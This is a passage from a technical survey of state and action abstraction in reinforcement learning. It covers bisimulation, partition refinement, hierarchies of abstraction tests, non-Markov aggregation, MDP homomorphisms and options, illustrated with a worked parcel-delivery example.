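The same idea appears in research on how people and animals reuse what they have learned. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) calls a state map reward-predictive if the coarse state is enough to predict the expected rewards of any sequence of actions. The paper contrasts this with a reward-maximising map, which only has to preserve enough information to find an optimal policy.

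Their main illustration is a grid of three rows and three columns in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for moving from the middle column into the right one. Merging the cells of each column is reward-predictive, and it is also homogeneous because moving left, right, up or down has the same effect on the column from every row. Merging all nine cells into one is reward-maximising because "right" is never a bad choice. An averaged one-state model gives "right" a reward of 1/3 and every other action 0, so "right" is still the best action in the model, though its reward predictions are wrong.

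In a second task, a different column is rewarded and a barrier stands in a new place. The one-state map is now useless, since the agent has to know its column to decide whether to go left or right. The three-column map still works. The agent needs new coarse probabilities and a new policy, but it can keep the same blocks.

This changes the transitions as well as the reward, and it relies on the blocks also being homogeneous in the new task. A barrier across all three rows keeps them homogeneous, but a barrier in only one row would not, because moving right would then be possible from two cells in a column but not from the third.

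The five-state example shows that reward-predictive maps can be weaker than homogeneous ones. A and B have the same expected rewards for every sequence of actions, so a map judged on only one reward may merge them, but a map that has to serve any later reward on its own coarse states must keep them separate. Even then, the map can't serve a reward that depends on a detail it left out. For example, if the coarse states are only "delivered" and "undelivered", they can't represent a reward that depends on the colour of the van, whatever the transitions between them. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) notes that in such cases the agent has to return to the detailed states and learn a new representation.

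### The partition-refinement algorithm

Dean and Givan's algorithm checks a partition and repairs it if it fails:

1. Start with a partition of the fine states.
2. Choose a block C, a block B (which may be C itself) and an action a. For each fine state in C, compute the total probability that a leads into B.
3. If these totals are not all equal, divide C into smaller blocks, each containing the states that share a total.
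4. Repeat until no choice of C, B and a leads to a split.

The algorithm only separates states that must be separated. If two states in C have different chances of reaching B, and B is later split, they must also have different chances of reaching at least one of its pieces, because the chances of reaching the pieces add up to the chance of reaching B. The two states therefore cannot share a block in any homogeneous partition obtained by further splitting. So the order of the splits does not affect the result, and the algorithm always ends with the coarsest homogeneous partition that refines the starting one.

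The starting partition determines what the algorithm computes. Dean and Givan start by grouping states with equal rewards to find the smallest exact model of a given problem. A test of whether every coarse reward transfers should start from the person's own blocks. The map passes if the algorithm splits none of them. Otherwise, the result shows the fewest extra distinctions that would make it pass. Starting from equal rewards could merge coarse states that the person wants to keep separate because a future reward might differ between them.

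The parcel with the coloured van has six live fine states, plus a seventh for when the episode is over:

| Fine state | Reward | Chance that "fast" leads to "delivered" | Chance that "slow" leads to "delivered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undelivered, dry road, red van | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Undelivered, dry road, white van | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Undelivered, icy road, red van | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Undelivered, icy road, white van | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
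| Delivered, red van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivered, white van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping by reward puts the two delivered states in one block and the other five states in another. Under the action "fast", those five states have total probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 of moving to the delivered block, so they split into a dry block, an icy block and the end of the episode. "Slow" causes no further split. After a failure, the parcel stays in its own block with a probability that does not depend on the colour, and both delivered states lead to the end of the episode, so the algorithm stops.

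The six live states reduce to three blocks: undelivered on a dry road, undelivered on an icy road, and delivered. These blocks no longer distinguish the van's colour, but three are needed, one more than the person's two live coarse states. Starting from the person's own blocks gives the same result.

### What the test costs

The number of splits grows at most in proportion to the number of final blocks, and the number of checks grows at most with the square of that number. For a model that lists every transition, *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) gives the running time of the standard method as about the number of transitions times the logarithm of the number of states, plus a similar term for actions. With ten million transitions and a million states, the first term is about 200 million basic steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation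 by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that any algorithm of this kind needs a number of steps of the same order in the worst case, even if nothing in the system is random.

*Improving Probabilistic Bisimulation for MDPs Using Machine Learning* (2023) tries to save steps by using a learned guess as the starting partition. This can help when the aim is a smaller model, but it is a risky way to test the person's blocks, because refinement only splits blocks and will not reunite two states that the guess wrongly separated.

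The main difficulty is that detailed models are seldom written out state by state. A robot with 50 yes-or-no variables has about 10^15 states. Dean and Givan's algorithm is designed for compact descriptions of such models, but they prove that finding the coarsest homogeneous partition is NP-hard when logical formulas describe the blocks, even if the final description is short. It takes less computation to keep or drop whole variables. This may create more blocks than necessary, but the resulting model is still exact. For example, if the agent's model kept recording the state of the road after delivery, this method would return four live blocks instead of three, because it couldn't drop the road variable for delivered parcels only.

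Testing is easier with a complete candidate model. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two MDPs are equivalent. They also prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard, so allowing approximation can make the search harder.

If the transition probabilities have to be estimated from experience, a test can refute homogeneity but never confirm it. Twenty attempts at "fast" on each road would usually be enough to tell a success probability of 0.9 from one of 0.5. If "slow" succeeds with probability 0.70 on one road and 0.71 on the other, it would take about 17,000 attempts on each for the difference to equal two standard errors. Even then, a smaller difference could go undetected. Lehnert and Littman similarly point out that, without further assumptions about the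 problem, it may be impossible to estimate the worst-case error from a finite set of observations. Rarely visited states are the most likely to be missing from the data.

### What failing the test means

A failed test means two fine states in the same block have different futures. An agent that can see the difference may want to act on it, as the delivery robot does when it slows down on ice. For an agent that cannot see it, the past may help predict the future.

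Suppose the robot has no way to see the road. The earlier figure of 0.625 for the chance of ice after one failed fast attempt comes from Bayes' rule. The first attempt fails on ice with a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and on a dry road with a probability of 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, and 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.075) = 0.625. Each further fast failure multiplies the odds of ice by five:

| Failed fast attempts so far | Chance of ice | Chance that the next fast attempt succeeds |
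|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.543 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.509 |

After one failure, going fast once more and then slow is worth 0.9 × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.863) = 0.857, while going slow from then on is worth 0.863. The best action has changed, although the coarse state is still "undelivered".

One repair is to treat the whole history of observations and actions as the state. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) defines bisimulation this way for agents that cannot observe the true state. Two histories are equivalent if every action gives them the same distribution of immediate rewards and the same chances of moving to each group of equivalent longer histories. In the parcel example, "slow" is equally likely to fail on both roads, so slow failures give no information about the road. Two undelivered histories are therefore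 equivalent exactly when they contain the same number of fast failures. That number has no upper limit, so the coarse state "undelivered" splits into infinitely many blocks.

Most of those blocks hardly matter, however. If the robot always goes fast, only 7% of deliveries reach a second failure. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) also treat histories as states, but they weight differences between histories by how often the agent visits them. Their definition allows fewer coarse states but is no longer exact.

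Failing the test doesn't always make the past informative. In the original example, the past matters because the road stays the same throughout the episode. Suppose instead that the road were dry or icy at random at each step, independently of other steps, with the same probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The two roads would still fail the test, since 0.9 differs from 0.5. But a failed attempt would not help predict the next one, and a robot that could not see the road would always have a 0.8 chance of success. Its forecast of 0.878 would be correct on average. A robot that could see the road would do better, earning an average of 0.884 by going slow whenever there was ice.

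### How rarely the condition holds exactly

Homogeneity requires many exact equalities, and systems that weren't designed to satisfy them rarely do. If white vans were even one in ten thousand more likely to succeed with "fast", the algorithm would separate them from red ones and return five live blocks instead of three. In a model with many such small differences, refinement can continue until almost every fine state has its own block.

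Zhao and colleagues say that requiring rewards and transitions to be preserved exactly is often too restrictive for practical applications, and Zhang says the same about state maps learned from data. According to *The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024), merging states destroys the Markov property for most transition matrices. The paper still uses merged models, on the grounds that a model without this property can be the most useful one available, for instance because people can understand it. The best places to look for exact homogeneity are games and simulations with built-in symmetry, and states that differ only in details that don't affect the task, such as the colour of a van.

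Passing the test exactly does not guarantee stability either. Two parked vans that never move and never earn anything are bisimilar. If one of them gains a 0.001 chance per step of being towed away, it will eventually be towed with probability 1. A measure of difference that ignores delay therefore jumps from 0 to 1, however small the chance per step. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) studies such jumps in Markov chains and shows that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given bisimilar pair is at risk. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) identifies pairs that are safe. Roughly, these are pairs for which two copies of the system, started in the two states and run side by side, can be coordinated so that they end up in the same state with probability 1. The parked vans never reach the same state, so small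 differences can accumulate indefinitely.

Discounting makes this problem much milder. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for the towed van would raise its value by only about 0.009, because the tow truck is likely to arrive so late.

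## Weaker tests for a single fixed reward

Homogeneity guarantees that every coarse reward transfers, which is more than someone needs if they will only ever want parcels delivered quickly. Several weaker tests guarantee an optimal plan for one fixed reward and allow larger blocks. However, most of them depend on the fine model's optimal values, which are usually what the agent is trying to find.

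### Five levels of agreement

Li and colleagues' five classes form a hierarchy, so a state map that passes one test also passes all the looser ones. Several of the tests use the optimal action value Q*(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

The table combines the hierarchy with the theorems on planning and learning that Walsh and colleagues restate. Planning means solving the averaged coarse model and lifting its best policy to the fine-grained model. The Q-learning agent observes only the coarse state.

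| What merged states have in common | Is the coarse plan optimal in the fine model? | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of moving to each block | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The optimal value of every action | Yes | Yes |
| A best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle unless the agent keeps its behaviour fixed |
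| A best action | Not always | Not always; it can settle on a suboptimal policy |

In the second row, "every policy" must mean every policy that treats merged states alike, because a policy that drove fast only in red vans would give different values to a red van and a white van that are otherwise equivalent. In Lehnert and Littman's five-state example, states A and B have equal values under every policy but are not bisimilar, so the first two rows differ.

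The original parcel example fails all five tests, since the best action is "fast" on the dry road and "slow" on the icy one. Suppose instead that "fast" succeeds with probability 0.6 on the dry road and 0.5 on ice. The two states then share a best action, "slow", and its value, 0.863. Their optimal action values still differ for "fast", since one fast attempt followed by slow ones is worth 0.851 on the dry road and 0.838 on ice.

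All five tests are about finding the best policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) adds conditions for estimating the value of a given policy from data collected under another policy.

### Why a shared best action and value are enough

Suppose that the optimal value is the same throughout each block, and call it V̄(x) for block x. With a lifted reward, the optimal action values in the fine model are

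Q*(s,a) = R̄(φ(s),a) + γ Σ_y P_φ(y|s,a) V̄(y)

The reward term is already equal for all fine states in a block. Homogeneity also requires every probability P_φ(y|s,a) to agree across those states. Equal action values require only the sum to agree, which is one number per action. For the states to share a best action and its value, the sum must agree only for that action, and no other action may have a higher value.

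To see why the coarse plan is then optimal, put V̄ into the coarse Bellman equation. Averaging the probabilities over a block also averages the formula above, so

R̄(x,a) + γ Σ_y P̄(y|x,a) V̄(y) = Σ_{s: φ(s)=x} ω(s) Q*(s,a)

For the shared best action, every Q*(s,a) on the right equals V̄(x), so the average does too. For any other action, no term exceeds V̄(x), so the average can't either. The maximum over actions in block x is therefore V̄(x), so V̄ solves the coarse optimality equation. That equation has only one solution, so the coarse and fine optimal values are equal.

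An action can look optimal in the coarse model only if its average reaches V̄(x), which requires it to be optimal in every fine state with a positive weight. If a modeller gives all the weight to one representative state, and a second action ties with the best one there, the coarse planner may choose the second action even though it does badly elsewhere in the block. This can't happen if each action has the same value in every state of the block, because an action that ties in one state then ties in all of them.

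### When merged states share only a best action

The loosest test fails in a small problem. From the start state, action L gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while R gives a reward of -1 and leads to a state worth 10. The best action in both states is to go straight on, so the test allows them to be merged. With equal weights and no discounting, the merged state is worth 5.5. The coarse planner therefore values L at 5.5 and R at 4.5, picks L, and gets a total reward of 1 instead of 9.

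Changing the weights doesn't help because L and R lead to the same coarse state, so R always looks worse by exactly its penalty. Q-learning has the same problem, since it keeps a single estimate for the merged state. The failure can also occur when the reward is constant within each block. For example, the two merged states may both have zero reward but lead to different coarse states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 10.

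In an earlier version of the parcel example, "fast" succeeded with probability 0.9 on the dry road and 0.8 on ice. The merged states there also shared only a best action, but the coarse plan was still optimal because the agent could not choose its road. In the L/R problem, the agent's first decision determines which of the merged states it enters, and the coarse model does not distinguish between those states, so it lacks the information needed to make that decision well.

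Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives another counterexample, with only two fine states in a single block. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts:

| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 with equal probability |

Action α is better in both states. But an agent that always uses α spends its time in state 0 and earns 1/6 per step, while an agent that always uses β splits its time equally between the two states and earns 1/4. In a coarse model built from these long-run averages, β is therefore the better action.

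If both actions had the same weights, α would rank higher. The error arises because the weights depend on the agent's own behaviour, the same effect that lowered the recorded success rate of fast deliveries from 0.8 to 0.75. This example works for discount factors below 2/5, and Hutter notes that other examples cover every discount factor below 1.

### The colour-and-counter world

Walsh and colleagues compare three of the tests in a small grid world. The state consists of the agent's position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each have d possible values. Besides moving, the agent can raise the counter by one, for a penalty of 1, or raise the colour by one, for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour's number. The table shows which variables each test keeps and how the number of states grows with d.

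| Test | Variables kept | Growth in the number of states | Is planning safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | X, Y, colour, counter | d² | Yes |
| Equal optimal action values | X, Y, colour | d | Yes |
| Same best action and value | X, Y | none | Yes |
| Same best action | X | none | No |

With d = 100, each position on the grid has 10,000 combinations of colour and counter. If states are merged only when all their action values are equal, 100 of these combinations must still be distinguished, because the colour affects the penalty for changing it. If only the best action and its value must match, the colour can be dropped too, because changing it is never worthwhile. A person who thinks only in terms of positions would misjudge the penalty for changing colour, but this would not reduce their reward.

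The best move depends only on X, so the loosest test also drops Y. The planner then merges positions with different values, so it produces a suboptimal policy. Of the five tests, the one for a best action and its value gives the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning.

Walsh and colleagues reuse the list of relevant variables. Their algorithm solves a sample of problems, merges states in each, and keeps every variable that mattered in at least one of them. It then uses only those variables to plan in a new problem. The guarantee requires a large sample, because an unusual new problem might depend on a variable that didn't matter in any of the sampled ones.

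### The price of a weaker test

The tests in the last three rows of the hierarchy all require optimal values or best actions from the fine model. Checking a person's coarse states therefore requires solving the fine problem with the lifted reward, which already gives the agent an optimal policy. Hutter makes the same objection to his own construction. The check can still be worthwhile if its result is reused, for instance in a family of similar problems or to show that a simple device can safely follow the coarse plan.

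A merge that is safe for one reward may be unsafe for another. In the parcel example in which "fast" succeeds with probability 0.6 on the dry road and 0.5 on ice, and "slow" succeeds with probability 0.7 on both, the coarse plan is "slow", which is optimal on both roads. If the person then adds a penalty of 0.02 for each slow attempt because it uses more battery, the transition probabilities and the coarse states stay the same.

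| Policy | Dry road | Icy road | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.844 | 0.818 | 0.838 |
| Always slow, with the new cost | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 |

The best action is now "fast" on the dry road and "slow" on ice, so the merge fails even the loosest test. The coarse planner switches to "fast" everywhere and loses about 0.017 on ice. A homogeneity test would have detected the problem before the reward changed, because 0.6 differs from 0.5.

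*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* introduces state maps whose guarantee holds with respect to a distribution of tasks, a compromise between testing one reward and testing all of them. This suits someone who can't say what they will want next but can say roughly what kinds of things they tend to want.

### Coarse models that are not Markov

The proof above does not assume that the coarse process is Markov, because it uses only the averaged model, which is an MDP by construction. Hutter develops this into a general theory in which the fine states are entire histories of observations, rewards and actions, so the world can depend on its past in any way. If optimal action values agree within each block, the solution of the averaged MDP is optimal in the original process for any choice of weights. He proves the corresponding result for blocks whose states share a best action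 and an optimal value.

Hutter's theorems also cover forecasts for a single policy. If a policy takes the same action and has the same value throughout each block, the coarse model predicts that value exactly. The forecast for "slow" in the original parcel example is an example, even though the coarse process there is not Markov.

His main illustration has four fine states in two blocks. One state in the first block always moves to the second block and earns no reward. The other moves there half the time, but earns a small reward that exactly makes up for the delay. With γ = 0.9, this reward is 0.237 and both states have a value of 4.74. The homogeneity test would separate them because their probabilities of leaving the block are 1 and 0.5.

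Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theory to maps that merge actions as well as states. Their example is a grid world that is nearly symmetric about its diagonal, so cells on opposite sides have similar action values. They then reverse the effects of "up" and "down" in one cell and adjust its rewards to leave the action values unchanged, which is one of infinitely many such changes possible. The cell can still be matched with its mirror image by comparing action values, but no longer by comparing one-step behaviour.

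Both examples rely on rewards that differ inside a block to compensate for differences in transitions. A lifted reward cannot do this because it is the same for every state in a block. If two merged states lead to different blocks, the values of those blocks have to average out to the same number, as they do in Lehnert and Littman's five-state example. In a model not designed for it, that would be a coincidence. The non-Markov theorems are therefore less useful for transferring a person's reward than the size of the class suggests.

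The theory does show how few coarse states a single reward can require. With rewards between 0 and 1, Hutter proves that every process has a state map with at most

(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^|A|

coarse states whose plan loses no more than ε, where |A| is the number of actions. For γ = 0.9, two actions and a loss of 1 on a scale where the maximum value is 10, the bound is nine million. It doesn't depend on how many fine states there are, even if there are infinitely many. But the map groups histories by their optimal action values, so it says nothing about whether the coarse states that a person happens to use are good enough.

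Hutter hoped for a much smaller bound based on a shared best action and nearly equal state values, but could not prove that the loss would stay small. Majeed and Hutter later wrote that merges based on nearly equal state values do not guarantee a small loss.

A learning agent has to estimate the averaged model from experience. Majeed and Hutter point out that the estimated weights depend on the action, unlike the fixed weights of Abel and colleagues. This dependence is harmless when optimal action values agree within blocks, because all weights then lead to the same solution. Hutter shows that simple frequency counts converge to a suitable averaged model under fairly weak conditions, for example if the process is stationary and its long-run frequencies stabilize. Majeed (2021) proves in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning also converges when optimal action values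 agree exactly.

Q-learning can converge to a bad policy when merged states have only their best action in common, so convergence alone does not guarantee a good policy. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) notes that an early convergence proof for partially observable problems left open what the limit meant. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual guarantees on how much data an agent needs to learn a model do not automatically carry over when the agent observes only coarse states.

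### Preserving average values

Zhao and colleagues relax the requirements differently. Their coarse model has to preserve the average value of the fine states that map to each coarse state, but those fine states may have different values.

They describe each coarse state by a probability distribution over fine states and collect the distributions as the rows of a matrix P_ν. If there is a state map, the row for a block contains its weights. More generally, the distributions can overlap. Let P^π and R^π be the transition matrix and rewards of the fine model under a policy π, and let P_U and R_U be their coarse counterparts. The two models match if

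P_U P_ν = P_ν P^π and R_U = P_ν R^π

The first equation compares two ways of taking a step. On the left, the agent moves between coarse states, and the result is spread over fine states. On the right, the starting coarse state is spread over fine states before the agent moves in the fine model. If both give the same distribution after one step, they do so after any number of steps. Adding up the discounted rewards then gives V_U = P_ν V^π, so each coarse value is a weighted average of fine values.

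Zhao and colleagues prove that if each list of transition probabilities P(·|s,a) is a linear combination of the rows of P_ν, then every fine policy has a matching coarse model. This condition requires at least r coarse states, where r is the number of linearly independent lists (their rank). In their example, every list is a mixture of two distributions, so two coarse states are enough however many different mixtures there are.

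When the coarse states are separate blocks, the condition requires the fine states inside a block to have the same relative probabilities whenever the agent enters it, wherever the agent came from and whatever it did. The original parcel example fails the condition because an unsuccessful attempt on ice always leads back to ice. If the road is instead dry or icy at random at each step, the condition holds, because every unsuccessful attempt leads to a dry road with relative probability 0.75. This version is not homogeneous.

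The coloured van is the opposite case. Its seven fine states form four homogeneous blocks, counting the end of the episode. But a red van never turns white, and the transition probabilities have rank seven, so the condition of Zhao and colleagues allows no compression. The two examples show that neither this condition nor exact homomorphism implies the other, although Zhao and colleagues present theirs as strictly weaker.

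They also state that their condition is necessary, which is too strong. Suppose there is only one action and one coarse state, whose weights are the long-run frequencies of the fine states. A step in the fine model leaves these frequencies unchanged, so the two models match whatever the rank.

Their definition of an optimal policy also differs from that of a person planning in coarse states. The search covers all fine policies, including those that treat states in the same block differently. When the road is random at each step, the search finds the policy of going fast on dry roads and slow on ice, which earns more than any policy based only on "undelivered". The method can help an agent evaluate its own detailed policies faster, but it doesn't show that a person's coarse plan is optimal.

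Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on random MDPs, clusters of states with few links between them, a four-room grid world, and a pair of queues whose servers the agent manages. Each problem had 100 fine states. With r coarse states, their first algorithm converged to the optimal value on every problem. With 80%, 50% or 20% as many, it didn't always reach the optimum and its performance oscillated.

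In the four-room grid, r equals the number of fine states, so the exact method does not reduce the number of states. Zhao and colleagues say r is typically close to the number of fine states in more complex tasks. Their second algorithm is therefore approximate. It uses fewer coarse states and adjusts both the policy and P_ν to raise a guaranteed lower bound on performance.

They compared this algorithm with seven others on problems with 3,600 to 6,400 fine states, using r/2 coarse states. For a given running time, it outperformed the others in every task except the four-room grid, where the results were similar and almost no method beat ordinary policy iteration.

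Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the speed to an implementation that uses matrix operations, while the competing aggregation methods use nested loops. With half as many coarse states as fine states, the leading terms in their estimate of the computation needed to evaluate a policy are only 37.5% lower than those for ordinary policy evaluation in the fine model. The algorithm also needs the full transition probabilities of the fine model.

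## Matching coarse actions and plans to the agent's actions

So far both models have had the same actions. But people usually think in coarse actions as well as coarse states. Someone who wants a parcel delivered thinks of "deliver it" as one action, while a robot delivering it has to issue thousands of motor commands. Before the agent can use the person's reward or plan, it needs to know which of its own actions, or sequences of them, correspond to the person's coarse actions.

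### Homomorphisms and the action map

Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, adds an action map to the state map φ. Each fine state s has its own map g_s, which sends every action available in s to a coarse action available in φ(s). The two maps form an MDP homomorphism if, for every fine state s, action a and coarse state y,

R̄(φ(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a)

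P̄(y|φ(s), g_s(a)) = P_φ(y|s,a)

As before, P_φ(y|s,a) is the total probability of landing in the block of y. Every coarse action must also have at least one matching fine action in every fine state of its block. If the action map leaves all actions unchanged, the equations reduce to bisimulation.

Transferring a coarse reward R̄ means defining the fine-grained reward as R(s,a) = R̄(φ(s), g_s(a)), which uses both the state map φ and the action map g_s. The reward equation then holds by definition, and only the transition equation needs testing. That equation contains no rewards, so maps that satisfy it work for every reward on the coarse states and actions.

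In one of Ravindran's examples, a robot delivers coffee to an office on a rainy day. The fine state includes whether the robot has coffee, whether it is in the office or the café, and whether it has an umbrella. The umbrella affects neither the coffee nor the robot's movements, so the coarse model can leave it out. The action map then sends "get umbrella" to the coarse action "do nothing".

### What a homomorphism preserves

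Ravindran and Andrew Barto proved that a homomorphism preserves optimal action values:

Q*(s,a) = Q̄*(φ(s), g_s(a))

The proof is much like the one for homogeneous partitions. The extra requirement that every coarse action has a match in every fine state ensures that the best value is still the same throughout each block.

To lift a coarse policy, Ravindran divides the probability of each coarse action equally among the fine actions that match it:

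π(a|s) = π̄(g_s(a)|φ(s)) / (number of actions in s that match g_s(a))

If the coarse policy picks an action with probability 0.6 and three fine actions match it, each fine action gets probability 0.2. An optimal coarse policy lifts to an optimal fine policy.

The equal division is only a convention. Matching actions have the same reward and the same probabilities of reaching each block, so any other division earns the same reward. The equal division can still look odd to an observer, because when the coarse plan for the coffee robot is to do nothing, the robot tries to fetch an umbrella half the time. A designer who dislikes this can put all the probability on doing nothing.

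Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, proved that the values of all policies carry over, not just those of optimal ones, so a homomorphism can be used to predict the value of any policy as well as to find an optimal one. For continuous states and actions, such as joint angles and torques, their proof covers only deterministic policies and one-to-one action maps. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, removed both restrictions. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) uses the optimal-value theorem to justify learning in a smaller model when feedback arrives late.

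### A symmetric grid

Symmetry is the standard reason for letting the action map vary from state to state. In a two-by-two grid, for example, suppose the agent starts in the southwest cell and earns a reward of 1 for moving into the northeast cell, which ends the episode. Moves always succeed, except that walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

A reflection in the diagonal from start to goal swaps the southeast and northwest cells. It also swaps east with north and west with south. The coarse model therefore has three states (start, middle and goal) and three actions:

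| Cell | Coarse state | Forward | Back | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | start | north or east | none | south or west |
| Southeast | middle | north | west | east or south |
| Northwest | middle | east | south | north or west |

With γ = 0.9, the middle has value 1 and the start has value 0.9 in both models. The coarse policy "always forward" lifts to a fine-grained policy that chooses north or east at random from the start, then goes north from the southeast cell or east from the northwest cell.

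If each action had to keep its name in the coarse model, the two middle cells could not share a block, because "north" reaches the goal from one and hits a wall from the other. In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto use a larger grid with the same symmetry and point out that Dean and Givan's method can't shrink it at all.

Now suppose the northwest cell has newly sown grass, and the person wants a penalty of 0.2 for stepping on it. From the start, north earns −0.2 and east earns 0, but both match "forward", so the reward equation fails. A modeller who averages the two gives "forward" a reward of −0.1 and predicts a value of 0.8. The lifted policy earns 0.8 on average, but going east every time earns 0.9. Finding that plan requires a coarse model with separate states for the two middle cells and separate actions for reaching each one.

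This failure can't arise from a lifted reward, only from a fine reward that depends on a detail the coarse model leaves out.

### Coarse actions that take many steps

The homomorphisms above match one coarse step to one fine step, but a coarse action such as "deliver it" may take hundreds of fine steps. The usual formalism for long actions is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in the 1990s. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state.

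An MDP whose actions can last several steps is a semi-Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities P(s′,N|s,o) give the chance that option o, started in s, ends in s′ after exactly N steps. Ravindran and Barto extend the definition of a homomorphism to this case by requiring agreement for every duration N:

P̄(y,N|φ(s), g_s(o)) = Σ_{s′: φ(s′)=y} P(s′,N|s,o)

R̄(φ(s), g_s(o), N) = R(s,o,N)

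Their example is a robot arm that moves objects between assembly lines. The coarse state records only whether the arm has a firm grip on the object and whether the object is at its target. The coarse actions are "grasp", "move" and "place". The action map matches "grasp" to an option for grasping cylinders or one for grasping blocks, depending on the object's shape. These options use different joint movements, but the coarse plan is the same.

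Durations have to match because of discounting. Suppose two options are both certain to deliver the parcel, one in two steps and the other in ten, and the person's reward is 1 on delivery. With γ = 0.9, the options are worth 0.81 and 0.35. A test that compared only where they end would treat them as the same coarse action.

Equal average durations aren't enough either. An option that takes one or three steps with equal probability takes two steps on average, but is worth 0.8145. For a single discount factor, matching the discounted totals Σ_N γ^N P_φ(y,N|s,o) and the expected discounted rewards is enough. For these totals to agree under every discount factor, the whole distribution of durations has to match, because a power series determines its coefficients.

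Such exact matches are rare, and Ravindran calls them doubly difficult for semi-Markov processes. He often ignores durations, which is safe if a task has a definite end and no discounting. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) proves an optimal-value theorem for a related model in which the agent chooses an option and an ordinary action at each step.

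A coarse action may also apply in only part of the world. Ravindran tested this in a building with five rooms around a corridor, where the agent had to collect an object from each room. The building as a whole has no useful homomorphism, but each room matches the same small model once it is turned the right way round. A partial homomorphism requires the equations to hold only inside the rooms, and maps all other states to one dummy state. The agent can then use one policy for "get the object and leave" in all five rooms. When the policy selects "east", the agent goes east in two rooms, west in two others and north in the fifth. An agent that learned this shared policy needed about 40 trials to improve its initial performance by 60%, compared with 110 for an agent that learned a separate option for each room. Both eventually performed equally well.

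### Pairing coarse states with options

Options that can stop anywhere create a further difficulty for coarse states, because the agent may pass through the same fine state while running different options or just after one has ended. The value of that state then also depends on which option, if any, is running. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, avoid this by using only options that can start anywhere in one block and stop as soon as the agent leaves it. A policy that assigns one such option to each block is an ordinary policy in the fine model, so its value loss is well defined.

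They give four conditions under which some coarse policy over these options has a small loss. The first three compare the available options with each block's best option, which follows an optimal fine policy until the agent leaves the block. In the table, n is the number of fine states and R_max is the largest possible reward.

| Condition | Bound on the value loss |
|---|---|
| In each block, some option is worth within ε_Q of the best option from every fine state, if the agent acts optimally after leaving | ε_Q / (1 − γ) |
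| In each block, some option comes within ε_R of the best option's reward and within ε_T of its discounted chance of ending in each fine state | (ε_R + n ε_T R_max) / (1 − γ)² |
| In each block, some option comes within τ of the best option's chance of ending in each fine state after each number of steps (tasks with a goal only) | τγn / (1 − γ)² |
| Every coarse policy gives an approximate homomorphism, with reward error ε_r and transition error ε_p | (2 / (1 − γ)) × (ε_r + γ R_max ε_p / (2(1 − γ))) |

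If the errors are zero, so is the loss. Abel and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if the loss is at most η, then every fine state has an available option whose value is within η of the best. In their statement this option can differ between fine states, but the coarse policy assigns only one option to each block, so that option must be within η of the best from every fine state in the block. The condition on option values, that each block has a single option that is optimal from every fine state in it, is therefore both necessary and sufficient for zero loss.

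In the parcel example, the undelivered states on the dry and icy roads failed all five tests for merging, because a lifted policy had to use the same fine action on both roads. An option can instead choose its actions by looking at the fine state. The option "deliver", which goes fast on the dry road and slow on ice until the parcel arrives, is optimal from both states. The person can therefore keep their two coarse states and lose nothing by choosing "deliver". They still can't forecast its value exactly, because it is worth 0.890 on the dry road and 0.863 on ice.

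To find that option, however, the agent has to solve the fine-grained problem inside the block. The best option may change when the person's reward changes.

Abel and colleagues tested the theory in a grid with four rooms, treating each room as one coarse state. With one near-optimal option per room, a standard learning algorithm found a near-optimal policy even with few samples. Adding more options per room slowed learning, although a near-optimal policy was still available. With randomly chosen options, the algorithm failed even with a million samples.

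### Realizable abstractions

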